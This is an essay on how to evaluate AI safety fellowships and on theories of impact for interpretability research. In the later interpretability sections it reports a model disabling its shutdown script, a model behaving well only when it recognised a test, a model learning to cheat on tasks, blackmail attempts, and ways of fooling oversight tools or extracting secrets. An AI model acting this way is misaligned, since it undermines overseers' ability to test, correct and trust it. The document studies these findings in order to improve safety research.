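Taplin and colleagues deal with this by drawing a dashed line, the "accountability ceiling", across the chart. The outcomes for which the organisation accepts responsibility go below the line, and the impact that motivates the work goes above it. A job-training charity might put "trainees hold steady jobs" just below the line and "poverty in the town falls" above it. The charity can raise the ceiling if it finds partners who provide childcare and housing, or lower it if too much turns out to depend on the local economy.

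The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) differs slightly. Grantees use its checklist to check whether it seems fair to hold the programme accountable for each outcome, which amounts to the same test. But they also check whether the stated impact is within the programme's power to achieve. A safety fellowship could not honestly tick that box if its impact were "a lower risk of human extinction". It would have to name a smaller impact, or use Taplin and colleagues' version and put extinction above the line. The guide also expects the impact within seven to ten years, which is awkward for people who expect AI to match human abilities across the board within a few years.

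The ceiling lets a small organisation be honest about its reach, but it also lets an organisation choose an easy test. If the invented fellowship put its ceiling just above "fellows finish a project", it could report a success rate of over 90 percent every year. A funder should ask why an organisation put its ceiling where it did. The fellowship's ceiling belongs above the top row of its table, because the fellowship offers funders more people in the field and outsiders can observe who works where.

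### What a logic model leaves out

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation introduces its basic logic model with a family trip from Charleston to Des Moines. The family uses resources such as flight schedules and frequent-flier miles to book flights. The bookings produce tickets, the tickets lead to an enjoyable holiday, and the long-run impact is "continued good family relations". Readers follow the five boxes from left to right as a series of if-then statements. The chart gives no reason why a week with relatives in December would improve relations rather than strain them.

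A logic model of the invented fellowship would list $1.5 million and a team of mentors as inputs, three months of research as the activity, 30 finished projects as outputs, 18 fellows in safety jobs as the outcome and a stronger field as the impact. All of those numbers could be correct even if everyone who took a safety job would have done so without the fellowship.

Clark and Anderson (2004), in *Theories of Change and Logic Models*, note that such charts also omit how much of each thing is needed. In their example, a logic model lists an after-school programme as an activity and better reading scores as an outcome. A theory of change would add that pupils must attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days, and that the lessons must focus on reading. If scores don't rise, an evaluator who knows that pupils came once a week has a likely explanation. For the fellowship, the equivalent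 claim is that three months is long enough to learn how to do research. If it takes a year, the fellowship could run perfectly and still teach too little.

Logic models are still useful. *An Introduction to Theory of Change* treats them as tactical charts within a larger strategy, so one theory of change may need several, one for each outcome. The fellowship could have one for recruitment and another for mentoring. Clark and Anderson suggest working out the theory first, then condensing it into a logic model for board members and others who want a quick overview of the programme. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation provides a second template for the theory, with boxes for the problem, the factors that might help or hinder, and the assumptions.

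Calling something a theory of change also doesn't guarantee that it contains one. Ten years after one of Weiss's papers on the subject, Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that programme theory had become commonplace but that evaluators often used it simplistically.

### From 18 jobs to three

A year after the hypothetical fellowship ends, 18 of its 30 fellows hold safety jobs, which beats the staff's target of 15. The staff accurately report a placement rate of 60 percent.

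Suppose, though, that 12 of the 18 would have found safety jobs without the fellowship. That leaves six. Suppose also that three of those six beat an equally good candidate who would otherwise have taken the post. That leaves three people, or 10 percent of the fellows, by whom the field has actually grown:

18 placements × 1/3 who would not have entered anyway × 1/2 whose role nobody as good would have filled = 3

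The fellowship cost $1.5 million, which is about $83,000 per placement but $500,000 per additional researcher. The second figure might still be good value, but a funder who sees only the first would think the fellowship six times as cost-effective as it is.

The calculation is a little too pessimistic in one respect, because a candidate who loses a job to a fellow might take another safety job that would otherwise have gone unfilled, in which case the field still gains someone. To know how often that happens, the staff would have to track the candidates who lost jobs to fellows.

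In practice, the staff might not know about all 18. If they surveyed the fellows and only 14 replied, 12 of them with safety jobs, the placement rate would appear to be 86 percent. Fellows with good news have more reason to reply, so readers can learn very little from a placement rate without the response rate.

### Judging cause without an experiment

The staff can count the 18, but the 12 are a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The cleanest way to find out would be to admit applicants by lottery and compare winners with losers. Where that isn't practical, many evaluators use contribution analysis, a method developed by John Mayne, a Canadian adviser on public-sector performance. Mayne's short guide, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), was written for an agricultural research initiative, and it sets out six steps:

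1. State the question about cause, and how confident the answer needs to be.
2. Write the theory of change, including the risks to each link.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble it into an account of the programme's contribution, and look for the weak points.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise the account, and repeat if necessary.

Mayne would accept that the programme contributed if four things are true. The theory is plausible, and at least some of the main people involved accept it. Staff carried out the activities. The expected results appeared in the expected order. The evaluator has looked at other influences and either found them unimportant or given them their share of the credit.

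The amount of evidence needed depends on what is already known. A vaccination programme may only need to count injections, because earlier research has established that the vaccine works. Safety fellowships have no such research behind them, so counting completed projects is not enough. Mayne also separates what a programme controls directly, what it influences through contact with people, and what it influences only indirectly. The invented fellowship controls its teaching, influences its fellows, and only indirectly influences whom employers hire. The theory is usually weakest where influence is indirect, and the argument about the 12 and the three has to be settled there.

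Mayne says that the question of how much of an outcome the programme caused may have no answer, and suggests asking instead whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. The second question is much easier to answer for the fellowship, because it made a difference whether it added three people or 18.

Other evaluators disagree about what the method can show. Weitzman and Silver's *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative* reports that some researchers doubt whether a theory-of-change evaluation can rule out rival explanations. White and Phillips (2012) are more hopeful. They think evaluators can establish cause beyond reasonable doubt, even for programmes with too few cases for a statistical comparison, if they write down the rival explanations alongside the theory and collect evidence on each. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's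 *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* says the spread of the method has left people unsure what kinds of claim it supports.

For the fellowship, the obvious rival explanation is that it picked people who would have succeeded anyway. The staff could look for evidence of this in old application forms, such as earlier safety research or a competing job offer. Unlike most of Mayne's programmes, the fellowship also has a long list of similar people who wanted to take part but did not, because safety fellowships get far more applicants than they can accept.

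### An audit of 17 talent programmes

In 2026 an independent evaluation specialist audited 17 programmes that recruit or train people for AI safety work. They included the research fellowships MATS, LASR Labs and PIBBSS, the training programme ARENA, the course provider BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the policy-focused Talos and Horizon fellowships. The auditor estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. The auditor used AI to extract claims about results from the programmes' public documents, then checked every figure against the live page.

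| What the programme has published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Where a programme discussed what would have happened without it, it relied on participants' own answers. Yet according to the auditor, all 17 programmes score applicants numerically, reject a large majority of them and keep their contact details.

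The headline numbers are hard to compare. LASR Labs claims that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos gives 70 percent, or 58 of 83 alumni, in a donation appeal. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates. Some programmes publish different figures in different places, and the auditor suspected this was only because nobody had updated the old ones.

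AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The auditor inferred that rigour falls as funding rises. A MATS staff member suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. Both explanations could be true. If the second is, funders have been giving large sums without requiring published evidence.

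MATS was one of the more open programmes in the audit. Its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* drew on a 2024 survey answered by 72 people, or 46 percent of the alumni of its first four cohorts. Of these respondents, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines a wide range of likelihoods. The auditor was more struck that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen on safety research might well have found another way into it.

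Participants can also be wrong about what a programme did for them. An article on NextBillion, a site about business in developing countries, describes an advice service for farmers that its providers evaluated in 2024 with an opinion survey and a randomised trial. In the survey, more farmers were enthusiastic about the service than critical of it, but the trial found that it had failed in its main aim of teaching them better farming practices. Researchers may be better judges of a fellowship than farmers are of a lesson, but fellows have the harder task of judging how their careers would have gone without the fellowship.

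Alumni are probably more reliable about how a programme helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis posted outside MATS's website, describes a 2025 survey with 123 respondents and warns that keen and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These benefits count differently in the arithmetic above, because better skills can give the field a researcher it would not have had, whereas a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job instead of another.

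The programmes' totals can also overlap, because when someone who has done two fellowships gets a job, both programmes can count it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that over 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly rejected with those who were narrowly admitted. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. Someone who scores 79 is probably about as able as someone who scores 80, but only the second gets in. If applicants who scored 80 are much more likely to have safety jobs eighteen months later than those who scored 79, the fellowship is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off.

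The design works only if people near the line are alike, and there is some evidence that they are. The auditor cites an exercise in which a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating barely moved, but individual ratings shifted by well over a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who turned out best had initially been rated "below average". *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another unsigned analysis from the same outside site, found that application data explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who was admitted but not how well they did.

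Applicants would not have to fill in a survey, since anyone can look up where people work and what they have published. The auditor's main outcome would be full-time safety work after eighteen months, with publications as a secondary outcome. Programmes would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for the study, because people submitted their applications for selection.

Small cohorts are a bigger problem. Suppose the invented fellowship followed up 30 near-misses and found 12 in safety jobs, compared with 18 of its 30 fellows. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with such small groups the true effect could plausibly be from about −5 to +45 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 20-point gap, a simple comparison needs about 95 people per group, and a proper discontinuity design needs more. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so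 the auditor suggested pooling programmes.

MATS might be able to do this alone. *MATS fellow selection* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, about 120 received offers and about 63 went on a waiting list. If few of those 63 later got a place, they are an obvious comparison group, just about large enough to reveal a 20-point gap. A standard regression discontinuity design would fit less well, because mentors made the final choices from their own ranked lists and there was no single passing score. An earlier cut-off sent roughly the top 600 applicants to the last stage, but those who only just cleared it almost never got an offer.

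Even a large comparison could mislead. If a fellow and a near-miss apply for the same job and the fellow gets it, the gap between fellows and near-misses grows even though the field has gained nobody. Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship, so the comparison would measure one fellowship against another. The auditor suggested an easy remedy for the first problem, which was to ask employers, when they hire a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the fellow. None of the 17 programmes has published this kind of information.

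The answer probably differs between junior and senior posts. A review by Weronika Żurek, which the auditor cites, suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. It also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. With that many fellows, an employer who misses out on one for a junior post can probably find another about as good.

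Someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, raised a different objection. They argued that the best three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has data. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has said that his organisation would not exist without MATS. This is only one person's account of his own career, but if he is right, MATS can claim credit for every safety job Apollo has created. The near-miss design therefore gives much stronger evidence on whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60 than on whether it should exist.

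### The replies from MATS

The MATS staff member who explained AI Safety Camp's assessment also gave several reasons why the lack of comparison groups might matter less than it seems.

One was that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. This is a real benefit that the figure of three additional researchers leaves out. Suppose the invented fellowship got the other 12 into their jobs six months sooner, and that employers would otherwise have left the posts empty for those months. The field would gain six years of work. The three additional researchers would contribute 15 years of work over five years, but only six over two. Someone who thinks only the next two years matter should value the speed-up as highly as the additional people.

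But speed is easier to measure than most things, because the date someone starts a first safety job is usually recorded. MATS could compare those dates for its fellows and for applicants it narrowly rejected. So far it has published alumni's own estimates, which are about papers rather than careers. Ten percent thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Other commenters pointed out that fellowships also save employers the cost of finding and screening candidates. Those savings could be valuable too, and employers could roughly estimate them.

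The staff member also said that the evidence exists but is private. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them. Nobody else can tell whether these include a comparison group, though they may be excellent, and the funder may understand AI safety better than any outside evaluator. While unpublished, the investigations can't help smaller donors or applicants choose between fellowships, and other programmes can't learn from them. One critic added that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grants, which is different from measuring what a grantee caused. The staff member agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, but thought it would need scarce expertise in AI safety strategy. That seems right for judging the value of research, but finding out how many near-misses have safety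 jobs doesn't require that expertise.

The staff member also argued that the most important benefit is lower existential risk, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that the available substitute measures may be highly misleading. This is true, and it is the best of the replies. It limits what a comparison could prove but gives no reason to leave the earlier links untested. If the fellowship added no researchers, sped nobody up and saved employers no effort, it can hardly have reduced risk by adding researchers. And if placement figures are misleading, they are also misleading when programmes publish them in recruitment posts.

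MATS had better reasons to resist a commenter's proposed lottery. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best might leave if MATS assigned them people at random. The staff member also compared the situation to wartime, thought every cohort mattered, and said the most important results took six to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that comparing past applicants would not change any admission decisions. The wait isn't a problem either, because MATS has been running since the winter of 2021–22 and its early applicants have had years to find jobs.

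The audit led ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes audited, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and ML4Good chose the outcome measures before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to add one for its next cohort. None of the 17 audited programmes appears to have published an impact assessment since the audit.

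### Above the ceiling

Suppose the invented fellowship did everything the auditor asked and proved that it had added three researchers. All three would count equally in its results, whatever they worked on. One might develop a test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. Another might spend five years on a method that fails. The third might make models easier to control and therefore more profitable, which could lead companies to build stronger ones sooner.

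As an example like the third case, the MATS staff member cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They noted serious disagreement over whether it has been good or bad for safety. If it has been bad, a fellowship that placed ten people on that work did more harm than one that placed none, even though the first fellowship's placement rate would look better.

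Following the fellows for longer would help only a little. After five years the staff could see whether a fellow's method worked and whether an AI company had adopted it, which would raise the ceiling by a link or two. They would still need an argument, based on the research rather than the fellowship, that the method makes a catastrophe less likely.

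## Starting from a line of research: theories of impact

To show that a new method makes a catastrophe less likely, a researcher has to connect a laboratory result to a choice that someone else makes, perhaps years later. Dafoe divides this connection into two stages, in which research first produces assets and the assets then help someone make an important decision well.

The decision-maker could be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared view of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers whom powerful people trust.

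### Papers and people

Dafoe calls the narrowest view of these assets the product model, which holds that research is worth funding mainly for its written answers to specific, important questions. The model suits problems that researchers can define in advance, such as how to make a Covid-19 vaccine. Dafoe thinks researchers help keep it popular because funders like a concrete story about results, and academic careers depend heavily on publications.

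On the field-building model, research is valuable mostly for its effects on researchers and their field. AI governance research draws in experts from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent, and gives standing to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. It also trains junior researchers and helps them find jobs. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product.

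Suppose a lawyer spends a year on a report about how countries could inspect one another's data centres, and no official ever reads it. The year was wasted on the product model, but not on the field-building model, because the lawyer now understands AI chips, knows a dozen engineers, and may be the person a foreign ministry calls when negotiations start four years later. If Dafoe is right, a funder who counts only written answers misses about four-fifths of the value of a typical project.

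The 80 percent figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and it covers only AI governance. Dafoe thinks the product model undervalues technical safety research as well, but gives no figure for that. The estimate also does little to help a funder choose between projects, since almost any year of research makes the researcher more competent. Dafoe still advises aiming for good written work. Governments similarly award basic science grants on the merit of the research, although they justify the spending by the skills and businesses it produces.

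The field-building model has the same problem as the fellowships, because the lawyer might have moved into AI governance without the grant.

Which assets are worth having depends on who will make the important decisions, and that depends on what kind of danger AI poses. If the main danger is a single superintelligent system, a few developers will make most of the choices that matter, and research should reach their staff. Dafoe also takes seriously the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and could disrupt war, work and politics without anyone being careless or malicious. He points out that nobody in particular was to blame for the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. On this view, many institutions will make the important decisions, and it is hard to predict what expertise they will need. This is one reason Dafoe favours a broad portfolio. Another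 is that he expects any blueprint for international control of AI drawn up many years ahead to fail.

### Nanda's list

The product model may not suit technical research either, because researchers can agree on what a tool does and still disagree about how it would reduce risk. The best-documented case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers in its "mechanistic" branch try to trace a model's computations step by step.

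In 2022 Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 20 arguments for why interpretability would reduce existential risk in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He wrote the list in one to three hours, drawing on arguments he had heard, and warned that some of them overlap. One is that interpretability may not need a theory of impact, since it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding AI systems would not help.

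A small discussion group gave 19 of the arguments scores out of ten. The table shows the five highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring arguments, and adds who would have to use the results.

| Rank | How interpretability would reduce risk | Who would have to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It shows why a model misbehaves, which speeds up other safety research | Safety researchers |
| 2 | It detects deception in a trained model | The developer |
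| 3 | It checks a trained model for misalignment of any kind before release | The developer |
| 4 | It finds real examples of failures that people have only theorised about | Safety researchers, and then the sceptics they hope to convince |
| 5 | It checks each stage of a scheme that builds stronger aligned systems out of weaker ones | The developer |
| 17 | It lets people learn how a model does a task and then do the task themselves, so nobody has to deploy the model | Whoever wants the task done |
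| 18 | It gives regulators a way to audit models, so they can write better rules | Regulators |
| 19 | It lets rival developers inspect one another's systems and so trust one another | Rival developers |

Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff and told readers not to take them seriously. Still, the two lowest-rated arguments depend on governments or competitors changing what they do, while the highest-rated one depends only on other safety researchers. The group may have thought outsiders were unlikely to use the tools, or its members may have found it easier to imagine their colleagues using them.

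### Auditing a finished model

Auditing a trained model, which ranked third, was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. The five engineers' inspection tool described earlier is an audit of this kind.

Nanda favoured audits because an interpretability tool used only after training creates no pressure for the model to fool it. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score, so if the score includes the tool's output, the adjustments may produce a model that fools the tool. Nanda compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by sophisticated aliens. Without feedback, the person would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that the aliens could not detect.

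Others in the group preferred to use the tools during training. They thought a model would have to deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, and that a tool that caught the clumsy deception could steer training away from deception altogether. A commenter later thought Nanda's comparison with aliens was backwards, because people checking a very capable model would be more like five-year-olds reading an adult's mind.

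Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to audits for a different reason. He argued that if an audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, the developer shelves it, but a less careful developer then builds and releases a similar one, and the disaster happens anyway.

Shah did see one way for an audit to help, which was for the developer to show everyone else the evidence and so win time for safety research. But this needs a lot to go right:

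- The model would have been deceptive without the tool.
- People were still unsure how dangerous such systems are.
- The tool produced evidence that convinced most of them.
- The extra time made the difference between failure and success.

Using the tool in training requires only the first of these conditions and one other, that the tool removes the deception. Shah acknowledged that comparing the number of conditions isn't enough, because some are much more likely to hold than others. If training against the tool nearly always taught models to evade it, as Nanda feared, using it in training would be the worse option despite requiring fewer conditions.

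Another commenter pointed out that a developer who finds a fault must also understand it well enough to fix it. If the developer trains a second model in the same way, whatever went wrong the first time will probably go wrong again. An audit is therefore most useful to a developer who already knows roughly how to build a safe model and wants a final check.

In March 2023, about a year later, Shah wrote that the original objection had understated the value of audits. If rivals know that a company audits its models thoroughly, they have less reason to fear that it will release something dangerous, and so less reason to race it. He had no firm view on how large this effect would be. His argument is similar to the one the discussion group had put last, that inspection helps rivals trust one another. An audit could be worth doing even if it never found a fault, provided that competitors heard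 about it and believed the results.

### The case against most of the list

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He taught newcomers to AI safety and regretted steering so many of them towards interpretability.

His broadest complaint was that people could achieve nearly everything on the list more directly by other means. Auditors can find out whether a chatbot gives harmful answers by asking it questions. People who want AI companies to cooperate can work on governance. Segerie expected that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, would be a far easier way to catch it plotting something. Interpretability might well do everything on the list and still reduce risk very little, if more direct methods would have done it anyway.

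Segerie also doubted that interpretability could do some of the things Nanda had hoped for. Nanda had hoped that it would help researchers predict how future systems will behave, but Segerie noted that it usually explains things after somebody else has noticed them. For example, researchers first observed "grokking", in which a model that seemed only to have memorised its training examples suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. They looked inside the model to find out why only after that.

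On deception, he argued that the parts of a model are not dangerous or safe in themselves. A component that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises weapons. He also quoted the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a model that would seize power given the chance may not be planning to do so now, so an auditor who searched it for such a plan could find nothing.

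Finally, Segerie thought interpretability might do harm. A better understanding of models can help companies build more capable ones, and a partial understanding can give them false confidence. He asked that a theory of impact explain why the benefits outweigh these harms instead of only listing benefits. That is a reasonable demand, and Nanda did not try to meet it in his list.

This mattered because so many newcomers were choosing interpretability. Segerie reported that it was the subject of 14 of the 16 final projects at the ARENA training programme in June 2023. He thought interpretability's best theory of impact was outreach, since it attracts technically minded people and shows them how little anyone understands about AI systems.

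Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought this was reason enough to work on it. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any line of research from scrutiny. Ngo's argument supports putting some people on interpretability, but it can't show how many. Ngo agreed that, on Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably choosing it too often.

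Shah's reply was less sweeping. He described his team's interpretability work as a bet on new "affordances", things that safety researchers will be able to do that they can't do now. For example, if two AI systems were trained by debating each other, each might be able to check what the other was really "thinking about" instead of only criticising its stated arguments. If a model did something alarming, researchers might be able to tell whether it had been deceptive or had merely lacked a relevant fact. Shah did not choose each day's experiments by reasoning backwards from these uses, because he thought nobody could predict which affordances would appear. But he wanted more researchers to test their methods on practical tasks, because people who don't really understand a model will fail at them.

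Shah also noticed that two of Segerie's objections, that the work could help capabilities and that models could learn to fool the tools, would apply to almost any technique for building aligned AI. He suggested that Segerie's real target was alignment research as a whole. Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and wanted to slow AI development until the world was ready. So their dispute over one research agenda was partly about theories of victory. Someone who expects companies to build very capable AI within a few years regardless will value tools for inspecting that AI more than someone who thinks governments can and should make the companies wait.

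Some of Segerie's technical claims have not held up. He wrote that interpretability was nowhere near being able to detect deception. In 2025, OpenAI researchers examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but a feature they had linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the ordinary model. This was a warning sign that the main behavioural test had missed, though it falls well short of catching a model that is trying to hide. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often make sense of.

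### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A month after Segerie's attack, *Impact stories for model internals* offered researchers a more careful way to compare such arguments. It came out of a workshop session and describes 11 uses for a model's internals, with three questions to ask about each:

- How much does a person have to understand for this to work?
- How much of the model does the explanation have to cover?
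- Does it require looking inside the model at all, or would another method do?

The third question is Segerie's main complaint in a form that researchers can apply to one project at a time. The second shows a difference that Nanda's list mostly obscures. Finding a dangerous ability in a model is informative even if the method is crude, but finding none tells a researcher very little unless the search was extremely thorough.

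In the debate over Segerie's attack, one researcher estimated that a nearly complete explanation of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if human concepts made it a thousand times shorter than the model. A developer would need something like that to prove that a model contains no deception, but might need only a paragraph to catch a particular lie.

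The workshop's participants disagreed about which uses were most promising. Before the session, a few AI safety researchers gave feedback, and each named a different favourite. This suggests that two people can both support interpretability but expect it to help in different ways, so a result that disappoints one may not matter to the other.

### The pragmatic turn

Sparse autoencoders made Segerie more hopeful about interpretability but had nearly the opposite effect on Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He thought that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time could still help, as long as other methods filled the gaps.

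In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the whole interpretability team had changed course. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged its progress by how accurately they could reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few features at a time. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. The team learned more once it tried to use them. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, and this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

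One of the team's main examples is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic compared its internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation. They then subtracted the difference while the model was running, which made it less likely to treat its situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

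In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed out that the years of work on near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. The method was crude, and the researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the model. But they had got a safety test working again while the company could still act on the result.

The team now asks each project to have a "North Star" and a "proxy task". A North Star is an intermediate goal on the way to a good outcome from very capable AI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't study future models, so the proxy task uses today's models and tracks the same problem, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers they had made progress towards the North Star. Projects can also start from curiosity,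 but after a set period, ideally about two weeks, the researchers should look for a task that shows they have found something real.

This means that success requires evidence people outside interpretability would recognise, such as a change in how often the model attempts blackmail. Finding a feature inside the model that seems to represent awareness of being tested is no longer enough. Researchers must also try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

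This partly supports Segerie, who had argued for simpler methods two years earlier. But the team still thinks interpretability has an advantage on certain problems, and Sonnet 4.5, which could recognize tests, is a good example. Developers could try to make their tests more realistic, but as models improve, they will probably recognize those too.

In a companion piece, a Google DeepMind team set out the theories of impact it still finds convincing. If a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code, interpretability could help its developer find out whether the model was scheming or confused and, if it was scheming, gather evidence strong enough to persuade other people to act. Interpretability could also provide monitors that take little compute and run all the time, show other safety researchers what their techniques have changed in a model, and influence what a model learns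 in training. The team chose uses that do not depend on a complete explanation. It hopes to show what a model did in a particular case, and has given up on proving that a model is aligned in every case.

Shah's objection to audits is weaker against this version. An audit that clears a model changes little if the model was safe anyway, but evidence that a real system schemed against its developer could change what rival companies and governments do. They would still have to see the evidence and take it seriously, and the team can't ensure that with better research.

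### Reactions to the turn

Ngo, again sceptical, argued in a comment on the announcement that reasoning about impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. He also worried about where pragmatic projects would end up. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently in tests could help developers fix misaligned models, or it could become a way to produce evidence for politicians and company leaders. Ngo wanted more people to work on fixing misaligned models, and to approach that work as a science.

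Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from modest, practical improvements, and that several of these could prevent a catastrophe. By the end of the exchange, they had narrowed their disagreement. Ngo thought practical work had some use, but he did not expect it to reduce risk reliably and thought some of it could easily do harm. Shah accepted that any such work might backfire but expected it to help substantially overall. Neither had evidence that could settle this, because the catastrophe they hoped to prevent lies in the future.

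Others questioned the proxies. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and then miss a model that lies strategically. One commenter saw a deeper problem, that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Researchers can currently extract secrets from a model by writing the beginning of its answer for it, partly because today's models don't expect this trick. The commenter therefore preferred to practise on models that researchers have deliberately altered to resemble future ones, for instance by training them to expect such tricks. Nanda's team trusts these altered models less, because their quirks may not carry over to real systems.

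*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post online by May 2026, attacks the compromise itself. It calls the approach appealing but "quietly broken", and advises committing either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. One problem it raises is that tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can make up thoughts the model never had. Better scores on a proxy task would not necessarily reveal this, because a made-up account could still lead to a correct guess about the model's behaviour. Researchers would then trust the tool in another case where the guess is wrong.

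The critique is right that a good score doesn't prove understanding. But Anthropic didn't need to understand Sonnet 4.5 to learn that its own tests had stopped working. Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what it is used for, as the workshop's second question implied. It can be enough for finding one fault, but certifying that a model has no faults requires the kind of understanding that Nanda's team has stopped pursuing.

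### Theories of impact under another name

Nanda's team and many others in the field call their arguments "theories of change". The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by Arb Research, covers dozens of research agendas, and most entries have a line marked "Theory of change". This line usually describes how the results of a line of research would make AI safer and rarely mentions a programme, its staff or the outcomes to check along the way, so it is a theory of impact.

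The shortest theory of impact, for a search for overlooked alignment ideas, reads in full: "Empirical search for 'negative alignment taxes' (prioritizing methods that simultaneously enhance alignment and capabilities)". An alignment tax is the lost performance or added cost of making a model safer, so a negative tax would be a gain. The entry doesn't explain why finding such methods would reduce risk. Presumably companies would adopt them without pressure because they also improve the companies' products, but the reader has to infer this. The entry also doesn't address whether the more capable models would bring new risks.

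The entry on pragmatic interpretability predicts that researchers will quickly develop tools with "immediate, measurable impact on real-world safety issues", such as detecting hidden goals. The table also includes two longer entries.

| Agenda | Links that the entry states | Links that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | Researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, develop monitoring and control tools, and use them to detect hidden goals and similar faults | Whether tools that work on today's models will work on later ones, and what a developer does after finding a hidden goal |
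| Reverse engineering | Researchers work out a model's "circuit diagram", predict how it will act in new situations, and can then audit it or safely change its goals | Whether anyone can complete the diagram for a large model, and who would act on the audit |
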